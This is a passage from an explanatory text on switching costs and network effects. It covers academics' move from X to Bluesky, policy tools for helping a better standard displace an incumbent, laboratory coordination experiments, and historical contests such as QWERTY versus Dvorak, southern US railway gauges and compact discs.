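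It found that 18% of the academics had opened a Bluesky account by December 2024, though the real figure is probably somewhat higher. The share was 27% among those who had used Twitter since the start of 2024. It ranged from 13% in medicine and health to 31% in the arts and humanities. Academics who posted about political topics or about Twitter itself were more likely to join.

People with many followers and posts on Twitter were also more likely to join Bluesky than light users. They had the most to lose by leaving Twitter, but they could join Bluesky without leaving. Quelle and colleagues interpret these users' second accounts as insurance against further changes at X. Suppose there is a 10% chance that X becomes unusable, and that a Bluesky account would then preserve half the value a user gets from X. The account's expected benefit is 1 for someone who gets 20 from X and 0.2 for someone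 who gets 4. If the effort of keeping it up is equivalent to 0.5, it is worthwhile only for the first person.

### Did contacts influence each other?

Friends might join around the same time because one persuades the other, or because they are alike and react to the same news. Quelle and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in two ways.

Brazil created a natural experiment on August 30, 2024, when it suspended access to X after a court order. About 7% of the Brazilian academics in the study who were not yet on Bluesky joined it within 30 days, compared with 0.37% across the whole network. The suspension didn't directly affect academics elsewhere, but some of them followed Brazilians who had moved. Before the suspension, academics abroad joined at similar rates whether or not they followed Brazilians. Afterwards, those who followed at least four were more than 7% more likely to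 join than those who followed none. Two thirds of that increase came in the first week.

The researchers also compared users on each day of the whole period. They paired each user whose contact had recently joined Bluesky with a similar user who had no such contact. They matched the pairs on characteristics measured at least a week earlier, such as country, field, Twitter activity and how many contacts had already joined. A user was more than twice as likely to join if a contact had joined the day before. The effect mostly disappeared within a week, and it was strongest when the two people followed each other.

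Even a doubled chance of joining was small, because only about one in 3,600 academics joined on an average day. The effect would have looked much bigger without the matching. Among users with one contact who had joined in the past week, 62% of the apparent effect came from similarity between contacts. Among those with three or more, the share was up to 93%. Matching can't account for similarities that the researchers didn't measure, so some of the remaining effect may also come from similarity. The Brazilian evidence is less affected by this problem, and it also points to real influence.

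To find out how people influenced each other, Quelle and colleagues simulated 5.2 million moves with known causes, trained a classifier to recognise each kind of cause, and then applied it to the real moves.

| Cause assigned by the classifier | Share of moves |
|---|---|
| Simple contagion, where each contact adds separately to the chance of joining | 63.6% |
| Outside events, such as the 2024 US election | 31.8% |
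| Threshold contagion | 3.6% |
| No contact or event | 1.1% |

These shares are less certain than they look. The classifier scored 0.70 out of a perfect 1 on simulated moves. The thresholds in the simulations also ranged from 0.1% to 25% of a person's contacts. At 0.1%, someone with 500 contacts joins after a single contact does, just as in simple contagion. In a separate test, well-connected people tended to join earlier, as simple contagion predicts. But Bluesky required an invitation until February 2024, and people with many contacts could get one more easily.

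The finding that a single contact was often enough is still plausible, and it doesn't mean that network effects were weak. In a coordination game, one contact can be enough when using both options takes almost no money or effort.

### Who stayed, and who left

Academics who quickly found their old contacts on Bluesky used it more. Quelle and colleagues found that people who followed 10 percentage points more of their available contacts on their first day stayed on Bluesky 16% longer and were active on 12.6% more days, not counting the first. This is what we would expect if people had joined to reach those contacts, but it doesn't prove that reconnecting keeps them there, because keen users might both look for contacts sooner and stay longer.

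Few of the academics who had joined Bluesky had left X. By early 2025, 18.6% of them had deleted their X accounts, compared with 11.5% of those who hadn't joined. About two thirds of the joiners were still active on X. Only 3.3% of all the academics in the study had both joined Bluesky and deleted their X account. Almost three times as many had deleted their X account without joining Bluesky.

So far, Bluesky's growth is much better evidence of how a challenger gains users than of how it displaces an incumbent. Most of the people who joined Bluesky were still using X, so Quelle and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the social forces thought to entrench incumbents "dissolve" when users can be on both platforms. Some may have deleted their X accounts later, since the largest wave of new users had joined Bluesky only a few months earlier, in November 2024.

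### Guarantees for the first to move

Using both options can be expensive or difficult, and it can leave the incumbent in place. Other methods are meant to get everyone to switch by changing the risks for those who switch first.

In *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt*, Avramopoulos (2016) looks for ways to improve the internet's basic protocols. The system that directs traffic between networks is open to attack, but an organisation that installs a secure version on its own pays for it without becoming safer. A law could require everyone to upgrade, but lawmakers in many countries would have to coordinate. Avramopoulos proposes two other arrangements.

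One way to leave the old option is for an outside insurer to cover the losses of early adopters if too few others follow. In the base model with q = 0.25 and a switching cost of 0.2, someone who moves when a share x of the others are on B loses 0.45 − x compared with staying. If the insurer promises slightly more than that, moving is always the better choice, so everyone moves and the insurer pays nothing. Its largest possible payout is about 0.05 per member of the population, which it would owe if 22.5% of people moved and the rest stayed. This resembles the price guarantees that B's owner could offer, but it would also work for a standard that nobody owns. The insurer would have to check that people were using B and not just collecting the money.

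The other arrangement is a vote with binding commitments. Users could promise to move together, but only if at least 60% of them sign. If 60% do, those who move are no worse off than when everyone used A, and the rest gain by following them. Signing therefore can't hurt anyone. But if nobody else signs, not signing doesn't hurt either, so a vote could still fail. To address this, Avramopoulos assumes that people sometimes drift into choices that do them no harm, which would let signatures build up.

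### Temporary subsidies and taxes

A subsidy can end once B has enough users to keep growing without it. Dong and Wu (2026), in *Building a Sovereign Benchmark*, show this for financial institutions that decide whether to maintain the systems needed to use a government bond as collateral. Each institution benefits more when others use the same bond. Use of the bond grows if the number of institutions using it is above a critical level, and dies out if it is below. A government can therefore pay institutions to use the bond until they pass that level, and then stop. As evidence that a temporary push can have a lasting effect, they cite Crouzet and colleagues' finding that a brief cash shortage in India permanently raised the use of electronic payments.

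Suppose that in the base model B has 10% of users, q is 0.25, and both switching costs are 0.2. Counting only one period's benefits, an A-user would need a payment of 0.35 to switch. If people switch one after another, the payment each needs falls as B grows, and reaches zero when B has 45% of users. The payments total about 0.06 per member of the population, a fifth of what each member would gain from a joint move.

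Because leaving B is costly, people who have switched to it stay as long as its share is above 5%, so the subsidy can stop for a while without them going back. If leaving B were free, stopping the payments before B reached 25% would send them all back.

Dong and Wu also warn that support could launch a network that would eventually fail, though this might take an extremely long time. This can happen when a bond is good enough for a large group of users to keep using it, but not good enough to be the long-run equilibrium when institutions sometimes make mistakes.

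*Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) proposes a temporary tax on both A and B for cases where a government can't favour one of them. In the model, people usually choose the option with the higher payoff but sometimes try the other, and they experiment more when less is at stake. The tax reduces what is at stake, and if it is high enough, A loses its majority. In one example, A's share falls abruptly from 69% to 15%. The government can then remove the tax, and the population settles on B.

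In the noise formula from the last section, a tax that takes half of every payoff has the same effect as doubling the noise, for example from 0.05 to 0.1. With q = 0.25 and free switching, B stayed below 1% at a noise level of 0.05 but took over in a few periods at 0.1.

With switching costs, the tax could do the opposite, because a 50% tax would halve the benefit of changing to B but not the cost. For someone who always picks the option with the higher payoff, it would raise the tipping share from 0.45 to 0.65. Leonardos and colleagues include no switching cost in their payoffs, so their proposal is more convincing for investors who can easily move money than for people who would lose their files.

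### Taking the old option away

A government or a firm can also withdraw the old option. *Changing the Game* (Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman, 2026) compares four kinds of intervention: changing prices, adding an option, removing one, and replacing one with another. It concludes that changing prices or adding options may leave people with the old option, while removing or replacing it can make them switch.

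This follows largely from their assumption that people stay at the old outcome if it is still an equilibrium after the intervention. New prices and options then fail by definition unless they eliminate that equilibrium. Removing A always makes "everyone uses A" impossible. Their main results also assume that the only equilibrium left is efficient.

A large enough subsidy does pass their test. In one of their examples, everyone gets 3 on the old option, and someone who moves to the new one alone gets 1. A subsidy of 1 for using the new option changes nothing, but a subsidy of more than 2 makes it worthwhile to move alone.

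The assumption also treats all surviving equilibria as equally hard to leave. In the earlier example where closing an A account cost 0.4, the share of contacts needed to get a person to start moving fell from 65% to 20% when people could use both options. "Everyone uses A" was an equilibrium in both cases, so Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues would predict no change, even though a much smaller group could now start a move.

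Withdrawing A can also make people worse off, as it would in the base model if leaving A cost 0.6. People also may not go where the government expects. When Brazil suspended X, 93% of the Brazilian academics who weren't yet on Bluesky still hadn't joined a month later. Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues argue that replacing an option often works better than removing it, because people then know what to move to.

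### Data portability and interoperability

Governments can lower the barriers to leaving without choosing a winner. Data portability lets users take their data to another service, which reduces the switching cost. Interoperability lets people on different services interact, so it works like a converter.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to receive their personal data in a machine-readable format, and the EU's Digital Markets Act requires large messaging services to connect with smaller ones for core functions. In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Marro and Torr (2026) also list Britain's open banking standard, US rules against blocking the exchange of health information, and the ACCESS Act, a 2021 bill in the US House of Representatives. They describe such measures as reactive, limited to particular sectors and slow to take effect.

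In the base model, interoperability appears to help a challenger more than portability does. The table gives B's tipping share at q = 0.25, calculated from the formula for a two-way converter.

| Share of the benefit available across services | Leaving A costs 0.2 | Leaving A is free |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.15 | None needed |

With perfect portability alone, B still needs a quarter of all users. Portability may also make leaving B free, and if B had only 10% of users, it would then lose them all. If half the benefit is available across services, those users stay on B even when leaving is free.

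But the buffer example is a reason to be cautious about partial measures. If a rule makes it somewhat easier to deal with people on B, but not easy enough for most people to do so, A-users may have less reason to move.

Portability also helps less if people can't find each other again. The academics who moved to Bluesky had to look for their old contacts, and almost half of those whose accounts Quelle and colleagues matched had changed their usernames. A downloaded list of contacts would be more useful if the new service could identify the people on it.

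Marro and Torr argue that AI agents will make interoperability cheap and almost impossible to prevent, because they can translate between data formats and operate websites as a person would. That would make it cheaper to switch services or use two at once, even if the incumbent refused to cooperate. But many platforms' terms of service forbid automated access, and attackers can trick agents into revealing users' passwords.

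## Laboratory tests

It is hard to tell from market data whether users are stuck with a worse product, because people disagree about which product is worse. In a laboratory, researchers set how much each option pays, which option comes first and what it costs to switch. They then pay volunteers according to their choices.

### Waiting for someone else to switch

Ballard and Boosey, in *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, tested how a switching cost affects two players who need compatible products. Their game resembles a company in which two departments each choose between two programs. Each program works with only one of the other department's programs, but nobody knows which. If their current programs are incompatible, exactly one department has to switch. If both switch, the programs are still incompatible and both departments have paid the switching cost. The departments can't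 discuss who should switch, and each would rather the other did. Neither program is better than the other, so the game isolates the effect of the cost.

Let G be the value to each player of being compatible at the end of the period instead of having to try again. Suppose the players know they are incompatible, and the other player switches with probability s. Switching produces a match if the other player stays, so it is worth (1 − s)G − c. Staying produces a match if the other player switches, so it is worth sG. If both players were certain to stay, either would gain by switching, as long as c is less than G. If both were certain to switch, either would gain by staying. When nothing distinguishes the players, the only equilibrium in which they behave alike is therefore a random choice that makes the two options equally good:

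(1 − s)G − c = sG, which gives s = (1 − c/G)/2.

Each player switches with probability s = 1/2 when switching is free. A switching cost lowers s, because a player will pay to switch only if the other is more likely to stay than to switch.

In the experiment, each player earned 190 points per period with compatible programs and 120 with incompatible ones, so a match was worth 70 points per period. After each period, the game had a 90% chance of continuing. G was only about 135 points when switching cost 10, and 152 when it cost 30, because players who failed to match would soon get another chance. The formula then gives switching probabilities of 46% and 40%. The cost should barely delay a match, since the chance that exactly one player switches is 50% when switching is free and 48% when it costs 30.

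The participants were 266 students at Florida State University. They could switch, stay, or have a computer switch for them with a probability they chose, so Ballard and Boosey could observe random strategies directly. At the start of each game, participants knew only that their programs had a one in three chance of being compatible, which gave them more reason to stay. The table covers the version in which compatible programs always succeeded.

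| Switching cost | Predicted chance of switching at the start | Participants who always stayed at the start | Predicted chance once players know they are incompatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11% | 50% |
| 10 | 39% | 31% | 46% |
| 30 | 20% | 57% | 40% |

Once players knew they were incompatible, they behaved much as the theory predicts. The average chance of switching fell as the cost rose. It was close to 50% when switching was free and somewhat below the prediction at the two positive costs. All but one of the 259 pairs eventually found a match.

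In another version, compatible programs succeeded only half the time, so a failure no longer proved that the programs were incompatible. Theory predicts an initial switching probability of 35% at a switching cost of 10 and 12% at a cost of 30, but participants switched about as often at either cost. They also gave too much weight to recent failures. If one player switches at the start and the other stays, the new pair of programs has a two in three chance of being compatible. One failure lowers this only to one half, so both should stay. More than half of the participants always stayed in situations like this, but others switched, especially after several failures in a row. Ballard and Boosey suggest that participants lost track of the probabilities, but didn't measure participants' beliefs.

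Some participants even switched away from a match they knew about. In the version where success was certain and switching cost 30, 83% of the partners they left behind then never switched, apparently expecting the person who had broken the match to restore it. A shared history can thus settle who should bear the switching cost, a possibility that the symmetric equilibrium rules out.

### Does a worse option keep its head start?

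In *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested whether groups stay with a worse option because it came first. Participants played in groups of four, with two people of each of two types, like buyers and sellers. Each participant did better when more people of the other type used the same option, and worse when they shared it with the rival of their own type. Each market lasted 15 periods, and only one option, the incumbent, was available for the first five.

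The following payoffs come from one of the games in *Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014). They are what each player gets after paying a fee to use an option, with the worse option relabelled here as the incumbent, A.

| Others on the same option | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody of the other type | 1 | 1 |
| One of the other type and a rival | 2 | 4 |
| One of the other type, no rival | 5 | 7 |
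| Both of the other type and a rival | 7 | 9 |
| Both of the other type, no rival | 8 | 10 |

Everyone gets 7 if all four use A and 9 if all use B, but anyone who is the only one to leave A gets 1. Switching itself is free.

Hossain and Morgan's experiment had 80 participants, according to a summary by HKUST (2010), where Hossain worked. Participants never got stuck on the worse option in any of 60 markets, according to the paper's introduction, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). When the better option arrived late and charged a higher fee, it took four periods to reach 90% of users. When the worse option arrived late, it attracted some users for about two periods. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of getting stuck exists "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets.

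The participants clearly thought ahead, because users who responded only to current shares, as in the base model, would have stayed on A after five periods in which everyone used it. But the conditions also favoured B. It was better for everyone and safer, since a player who thought the others equally likely to choose either option could expect 5.4 from B and 3.9 from A. All four players also got their first chance to switch to B in the same period, and they all knew it.

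### One payoff that changed the outcome

Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment with 48 Norwegian students and got nearly the same result. They then had another 60 students play versions of the games with a single payoff raised. In the game above, a player who used A alongside both players of the other type and no rival now got 19 instead of 8. Nobody receives this payoff when all four players use the same option, so "all use A" and "all use B" were still equilibria, and "all use B" was still better for everyone. Yet B's share stayed below 30% in the last ten periods, whereas it had ended above 80% with the original payoffs.

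Heggedal and Helland argue that risk dominance can't explain the failure, because B was still risk-dominant. But B's advantage had almost disappeared. Against other players equally likely to choose either option, B now paid 5.4 and A paid 5.25.

A technology's critical mass, as Keser, Suleymanova and Wey (2012) call it in *Technology adoption in markets with network effects*, reflects the size of that advantage. B's critical mass is the tipping share when switching is free. In the paper's model, the technology with the lower critical mass is risk-dominant, and someone who considers only each option's worst outcome would also choose it. In Mira and Tom's game, that technology is A, whose worst payoff is 2, compared with 0 for B.

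Heggedal and Helland's games have a similar threshold. A player does best by choosing the better option only if each of the other players is at least this likely to choose it. The table compares this threshold with what participants did when they first had a free choice. In the second game, the change also makes the worse option risk-dominant.

| Game | Threshold for the better option | Participants who chose it at first |
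|---|---|---|
| First, original payoffs | 37% | 75% |
| First, one payoff raised | 49% | 55% |
| Second, original payoffs | 44% | 69% |
| Second, one payoff raised | 54% | 45% |

The better option took over in the two games where its initial share was far above the threshold, and failed in the two where its share was close to the threshold or below it. Heggedal and Helland interpret the thresholds differently, as the probabilities with which players would choose the better option in an equilibrium where everyone chooses at random. Such an equilibrium is a tipping point, like q in the base model when switching is free, so a higher threshold makes the better option harder to establish. On their interpretation, raising the payoff should instead have helped the better option.

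The groups that failed to coordinate on the better option didn't settle on the worse one either, so they weren't locked in. In the final 15-period market, participants with the changed payoffs switched options 27% of the time from one period to the next, compared with 4% with the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland find that people tended to repeat choices that had paid them well, so an occasional payoff of 19 could keep them returning to A.

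A head start did matter, though. The following figures are the better option's average share in the final market of the first game.

| Payoffs | Worse option came first | Better option came first |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 99% |
| One payoff raised | 24% | 51% |

Each average covers only four or five groups, and the incumbents also differed in their fees. Heggedal and Helland found no sign in a separate comparison that fees mattered, so the order of arrival is the more likely explanation. A worse incumbent reduced the better option's number of users only slightly when the better option had a clear advantage, but by about half when the advantage was unclear.

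### When both options survive

Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, looked for conditions in which two options coexist. Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* (2012) describes groups of four or eight people of two types. The researchers expected half of their markets to tip to one option and half to remain split, but nearly all tipped, even when the options were identical. In further markets, where each option suited a different type of person, both options survived only when this difference in taste was much larger than the difference in quality.

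This supports the prediction from Arthur's model that A and B can coexist when tastes outweigh network benefits. It gives less support to Morris's finding that stable mixtures can occur on networks, because everyone in these small markets could deal with everyone else, so there were no separate neighbourhoods in which a minority could persist.

According to Heggedal and Helland, the better option was not risk-dominant in one version of the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Its share stayed at about 50 to 60%, compared with nearly 100% in the other versions. So when the better option was not the safer one, people did not converge on either. The long-run models predict that the safer option would eventually win, but the experiment's few dozen periods are too few to test that.

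### Leaving an outdated convention

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) let preferences change gradually after everyone had settled on A, whereas Hossain and Morgan's participants all wanted B as soon as it appeared. The experiment had 1,020 participants in 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each period, participants met a random partner and chose A or B. At first, everyone earned more from A, but one by one, at random, they all began to earn more from B. Partners who chose different options each paid a penalty, which was larger for someone whose choice was rare in the group.

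Once everyone prefers B, let b be the extra amount it pays and p the largest possible penalty. Suppose a share x of the group uses B and the penalty is p multiplied by the share making the other choice. A B-user meets an A-user with probability 1 − x and then loses p(1 − x), an average loss of p(1 − x)². An A-user loses px² on average. B is therefore the better choice if

b > p(1 − x)² − px² = p(1 − 2x),

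which makes the tipping share 0.5 − 0.5b/p, the figure that Andreoni and colleagues use.

Some people will move before B reaches that share because they expect their move to speed up the change. Andreoni and colleagues write γ for the number of periods by which a person expects their move to bring the change forward. That person moves once the share on B reaches 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p. If this threshold is zero or less, they are willing to go first.

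The next table shows how many such people a group of 20 would contain if γ is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of 1, one of the assumptions Andreoni and colleagues consider.

| Tipping share | b as a share of p | People willing to go first | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 14% | none | Group stays on A |
| 30% | 40% | about 6 | Group moves to B |
| 23% | 54% | about 11 | Group moves to B |

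The model predicts that groups will almost always move if the tipping share is below 35% and that the chance of a move falls quickly to zero above that level. In 96% of cases, it correctly predicted whether a group would move. Participants who started a move tended to be more willing to take risks and to dislike conformity more.

These results are the clearest laboratory evidence of excess inertia. At a tipping share of 43%, B is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant once preferences have changed, and users who decided in turn and reasoned backward would all move to it. The model nevertheless predicts that such groups will stay on A, because nobody is willing to take the loss from switching first. Below 35%, people left an option that everyone else was using, which never happens in the base model. The preset tipping shares can't show exactly where the change happens, because none of them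 was between 30% and 43%.

In some groups, participants set the penalty for a mismatch themselves. A low penalty would have made it easier to leave A, the outdated convention, but they set it too high and A survived. Users in a market would be doing something similar if they complained about a product but refused to deal with anyone who had left it.

People may also fail to follow others because they can't see that anyone has moved. Masiliūnas (2017), in *Overcoming Coordination Failure in a Critical Mass Game*, let participants pay to show their choice to their group. No group recovered from a coordination failure when this was expensive, but half did when it was cheap.

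### From a laboratory to a market

These experiments provide good evidence about causes. When Heggedal and Helland raised one payoff and B failed, they could rule out advertising, loyal customers and unnoticed differences in quality as explanations. The results are harder to use for predicting how often real users will get stuck.

In a group of four, each person is a quarter of the market, so two people trying B can tip it. Suppose the tipping share is 0.45 and each person has a 30% chance of trying B. For any member of a group of four, there is a 22% chance that at least two of the other three try B, which is enough to make B the better choice. In a fully mixed population of a million, the share on B would be almost exactly 30%, below the tipping share, so nobody else would follow. Hossain and Morgan's 60 successes are therefore weak evidence about large markets, though they may apply to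 a few big firms choosing a standard. Andreoni and colleagues' groups of 20 are a better guide, but each member still makes up 5% of the population.

Short periods and quick feedback also make experimenting less risky. A participant who moves too early loses a few points and can go back minutes later, while a company that replaces its software too early may be unable to reverse the decision for years, and may not find out for months whether its suppliers are following. But a short game also leaves less time to benefit from a successful move, which should make people more reluctant to start one.

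The switching costs were small too. Ballard and Boosey's highest cost was 30 points, paid once, in a game with a 90% chance of continuing after each period. By the conversion used for the base model, that is 3 points per period, or about 4% of the 70 points a match was worth. In the example with q = 0.25, the cost of 0.2 was 40% of B's advantage over A. Ballard and Boosey's results show that even a small switching cost makes people wait for each other, but not what people do when the cost is high.

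None of these experiments combined a better challenger with a cost of switching to it. Hossain and Morgan, Heggedal and Helland, and Andreoni and colleagues let people switch for free, while Ballard and Boosey's options were equally good. The experiments therefore don't test the base model's most distinctive prediction, that a better challenger with a moderate share will neither grow nor shrink. A direct test would start B at different shares and vary c_A and c_B separately.

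Participants also knew exactly what each option paid, and no firm could change its price in response. Experiments with real products avoid some of this artificiality. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, 2026) studies how actual searches are affected by default settings and by remedies that regulators might impose, such as screens that ask people to choose a search engine. Such an experiment can capture habits that no points table would reproduce. But people can change search engines without persuading their friends to switch too, so the experiment tests the cost of switching more than the difficulty of coordinating a switch.

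## Past contests between standards

Decades after a real-world contest between standards, researchers can still disagree about which option was better. It also matters what had to be compatible with what, and who would have paid to switch.

| Contest | What had to match | Who paid to switch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY and Dvorak keyboards | A typist's training and the machine | Typists and their employers | QWERTY survived |
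| Railway gauges in the southern United States | Wheels and track | Railway companies | All moved together |
| Compact discs against records and cassettes | Player and recording | Listeners | Compact discs displaced both |
| Two types of 56K modem | The customer's modem and the internet provider's | Few had to, as both were new | A third standard replaced both |
| DVD and DIVX | Player and disc | Few had to, as both were new | DIVX failed |
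| Charging plugs in North America | Car and charger | Carmakers and charging companies | Tesla's plug is displacing its rival |

### How QWERTY became the standard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the QWERTY keyboard the best-known example of lock-in. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, developed the layout while trying to stop the metal arms of an early typewriter from jamming. The gunmaker Remington bought the manufacturing rights in 1873. By 1880 the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs soon avoided jamming altogether. Some had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

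David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was designed from the start for Remington's QWERTY layout. A typist's memory of the keys had to match the employer's machine. Each new QWERTY typist therefore made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and each new QWERTY machine gave learners a reason to choose that layout.

Manufacturers adapted to typists because typists could not easily unlearn a layout, while manufacturers could by then change theirs cheaply. The base model does not include this difference, since it gives all users of an option the same switching cost. For the competition between layouts, David relied on Arthur's model, in which a small early lead can decide the winner.

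None of this requires QWERTY to be worse than its rivals. But David also argued that the industry had standardised too early "on the wrong system". The main evidence was the Dvorak keyboard, which August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s. In US Navy experiments in the 1940s, the cost of retraining typists on it was reportedly recovered within ten days of full-time work.

### The attack on the typing evidence

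In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. They made the same case for a general audience in *Typing Errors*, published in Reason in 1996. They got their copy of a Navy report on the Dvorak keyboard from a group of Dvorak enthusiasts, after several national libraries failed to find one.

The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak and gave 18 others more training on QWERTY. The Dvorak group's speed rose by 75% and the QWERTY group's by 28%. But the report compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. This counted some of the QWERTY group's early progress as part of its starting speed. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, that alone cut the group's measured gain almost in half. The report also didn't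 explain how the Navy had chosen the typists. Earle Strong, a professor who later ran his own keyboard tests, reported that Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, had conducted the experiment personally.

Later tests were much less favourable.

| Test | Training on Dvorak | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 83 hours | 75% faster than at the start |
| Strong's test for the General Services Administration, 1950s | Over 100 hours | Only back to their old QWERTY speed |
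| Western Electric, 1973 | 104 hours | 2.6% faster than on QWERTY |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | 100 hours | Up to 97.6% of their old QWERTY speed |

Strong then compared ten retrained typists with ten QWERTY typists of similar skill as both groups trained further. The QWERTY typists improved faster, and Strong advised the government not to switch. With such small groups, this evidence is also fairly thin. *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, a popular account, reports that Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out relevant facts about Strong.

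The Western Electric result implies a modest benefit. Someone who types for 1,800 hours a year and becomes 2.6% faster saves about 46 hours a year, and would recover the 104 hours spent on training in a little over two years. Someone who types for an hour each working day would need about 16 years. These figures may overstate Dvorak's advantage, because the study didn't give a comparison group extra training on QWERTY.

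The Navy's figures are also hard to reconcile with how employers behaved. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that an employer would have recovered the cost of retraining at least 23 times in a year, and they doubt that firms with large typing pools would have ignored such a return. David's explanation was that employers had little reason to teach skills that typists could take elsewhere. But if the Navy was right, a typist would have had to stay only two weeks after training for the employer to recover the cost. David's explanation is more plausible if Dvorak's advantage was small and retraining took years to pay off, but then staying with QWERTY also did less harm.

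### What remains of the dispute

The tests in the table all involved people who already typed, so they show the combined effect of Dvorak's quality and the cost of switching. A 1999 article in *The Economist*, reposted by the Independent Institute, argued that QWERTY must be efficient because retraining isn't worth its cost. That doesn't follow, because beginners have nothing to unlearn. If Dvorak were better, and beginners chose QWERTY only because everyone around them used it, QWERTY would be inefficient even if no trained typist should switch.

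Good tests on beginners could settle the question. Dvorak's own studies included some tests on beginners, but they compared pupils of different ages and abilities, in different schools, who took different tests. Even in those studies, the Dvorak layout's advantage seemed to shrink as training went on. Studies of hand and finger movements, which don't depend on training, find differences of only a few percentage points between the layouts. An advantage of 3% would put q at about 0.49 in the base model, so even without switching costs, Dvorak would need nearly half of all users before others gained by joining them.

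Computers made it much easier to use a different layout. The Apple IIc of the 1980s had a switch that changed its keyboard to Dvorak, and computer owners can now change layouts with little expense or effort apart from retraining. Few have done so, which Liebowitz and Margolis take as further evidence against Dvorak. Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017) argues that the main obstacle is the continuing inconvenience of being incompatible. It describes someone who considered carrying a Dvorak keyboard around but gave up because each Windows machine would need new drivers. This inconvenience is a network effect, because it arises only when other people's machines use QWERTY. It matters less to someone who types only on one laptop.

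The early history is disputed as well. In the popular version, QWERTY succeeded because Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, won a contest in Cincinnati in July 1888 on a QWERTY Remington. Liebowitz and Margolis found newspaper reports of many other contests. McGurrin won one in New York a few weeks later at 95.8 words a minute, barely ahead of a rival at 95.2. The same month, Thomas Osborne reached 126 words a minute in Toronto on a Caligraph, which had a different keyboard.

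These reports make it unlikely that one lucky contest decided the outcome. But Liebowitz and Margolis also conclude that the other keyboards "just couldn't surpass QWERTY", which is hard to reconcile with Osborne's speeds, even if the tests were not directly comparable. In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) tested several stories about QWERTY's origins and found strong support for David's and Arthur's arguments. In *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) write that David's article left many people with two misconceptions about the keyboard.

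David's account of how QWERTY became the standard is still plausible. People learn QWERTY largely because earlier typists did, which is enough to call it lock-in. But nobody has shown that typists would be much better off with Dvorak, so QWERTY is weak evidence that lock-in does serious harm.

### Railways that moved on the same day

A railway's gauge is the distance between its rails, and ordinary trains can run on only one gauge. In *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (2002), Douglas Puffert modelled railway builders who choose a gauge partly to match the lines they will connect to. As in the neighbourhood models, regions end up with different gauges, and early choices influence which gauge each region gets.

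Britain's broad railway gauge is a better example than the QWERTY case of a standard that lost despite performing well. Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Western Railway with rails about seven feet apart, while most other lines used 4 feet 8½ inches. The broad-gauge locomotives were faster in trials in 1845. But Britain had 1,901 miles of the narrower track and 274 miles of the broad, and a government commission recommended the narrower gauge. The Great Western finished converting its lines in 1892.

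Unequal switching costs also favoured the narrower gauge. A company can usually narrow a line by moving the rails closer together, but to widen one it may have to rebuild bridges and tunnels. The commission's choice may therefore have been efficient even if broad-gauge trains were better.

In the United States, most southern railways had rails five feet apart, while the standard in the north was about 4 feet 8½ inches. At the boundary, workers had to move freight from one train to another or change the wheels under the cars. Neither gauge was clearly better in itself, so we can set q at 0.5, with the southern gauge as A. Suppose a southern railway exchanged 70% of its traffic with other southern lines and 30% with northern ones. It would get 0.35 by keeping A. Before paying for the work, it would get 0.15 by converting alone and 0.5 if the whole South converted together.

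The southern companies were thus a cohesive group in Morris's sense, one whose members would not leave A separately. They left together in 1886, converting about 13,000 miles of track on May 31 and June 1. Crews had driven spikes at the new position in advance so they could move one rail inward by three inches.

Daniel Gross studied the effects of the conversion in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (2020), using records of freight on individual routes. The conversion shifted a large amount of freight from steamships to railways, but total shipments and prices on those routes didn't change. The railways belonged to a price-setting cartel, and Gross argues that it may have helped them agree on the conversion while also preventing the savings from lowering prices. Customers may therefore have gained little from the conversion.

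### Why compact discs could replace records

When compact discs went on sale in the early 1980s, many households owned large collections of vinyl records and cassettes that the new players couldn't play. Even so, compact discs were outselling vinyl albums in the United States by 1988 and cassettes by 1992. In *The Audio Compact Disc*, Lee attributes their victory over cassettes to better sound, equal portability and the ease of skipping between songs.

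The installed base of records was a weaker obstacle to the compact disc because listeners could use both formats. Replacing a collection of 200 records would have cost $3,000 if discs cost $15 each, but a listener could keep the record player, connect a disc player to the same amplifier, and buy discs only for new albums. Friends also did not have to switch at the same time, since people can listen to music alone.

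Listeners depended on each other indirectly, because record companies had little reason to release CDs until people owned players, and people had little reason to buy players until there were CDs. In *The Dynamics of Technological Adoption in Hardware/Software Systems*, Gandal, Kende and Rob (1997) found that player adoption and the supply of titles affected each other. In the version published in 2000, they estimated how strongly player sales responded to the price of players and the variety of titles, and found that variety had a significant effect.

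In the earlier example of people with accounts on two platforms, platform A survived because nobody had a reason to close their old account. Recorded music differs because listeners keep buying it. Once most new albums were sold on compact disc, shops and record companies had less reason to supply the older formats, so even people happy with their record players found fewer records to buy.

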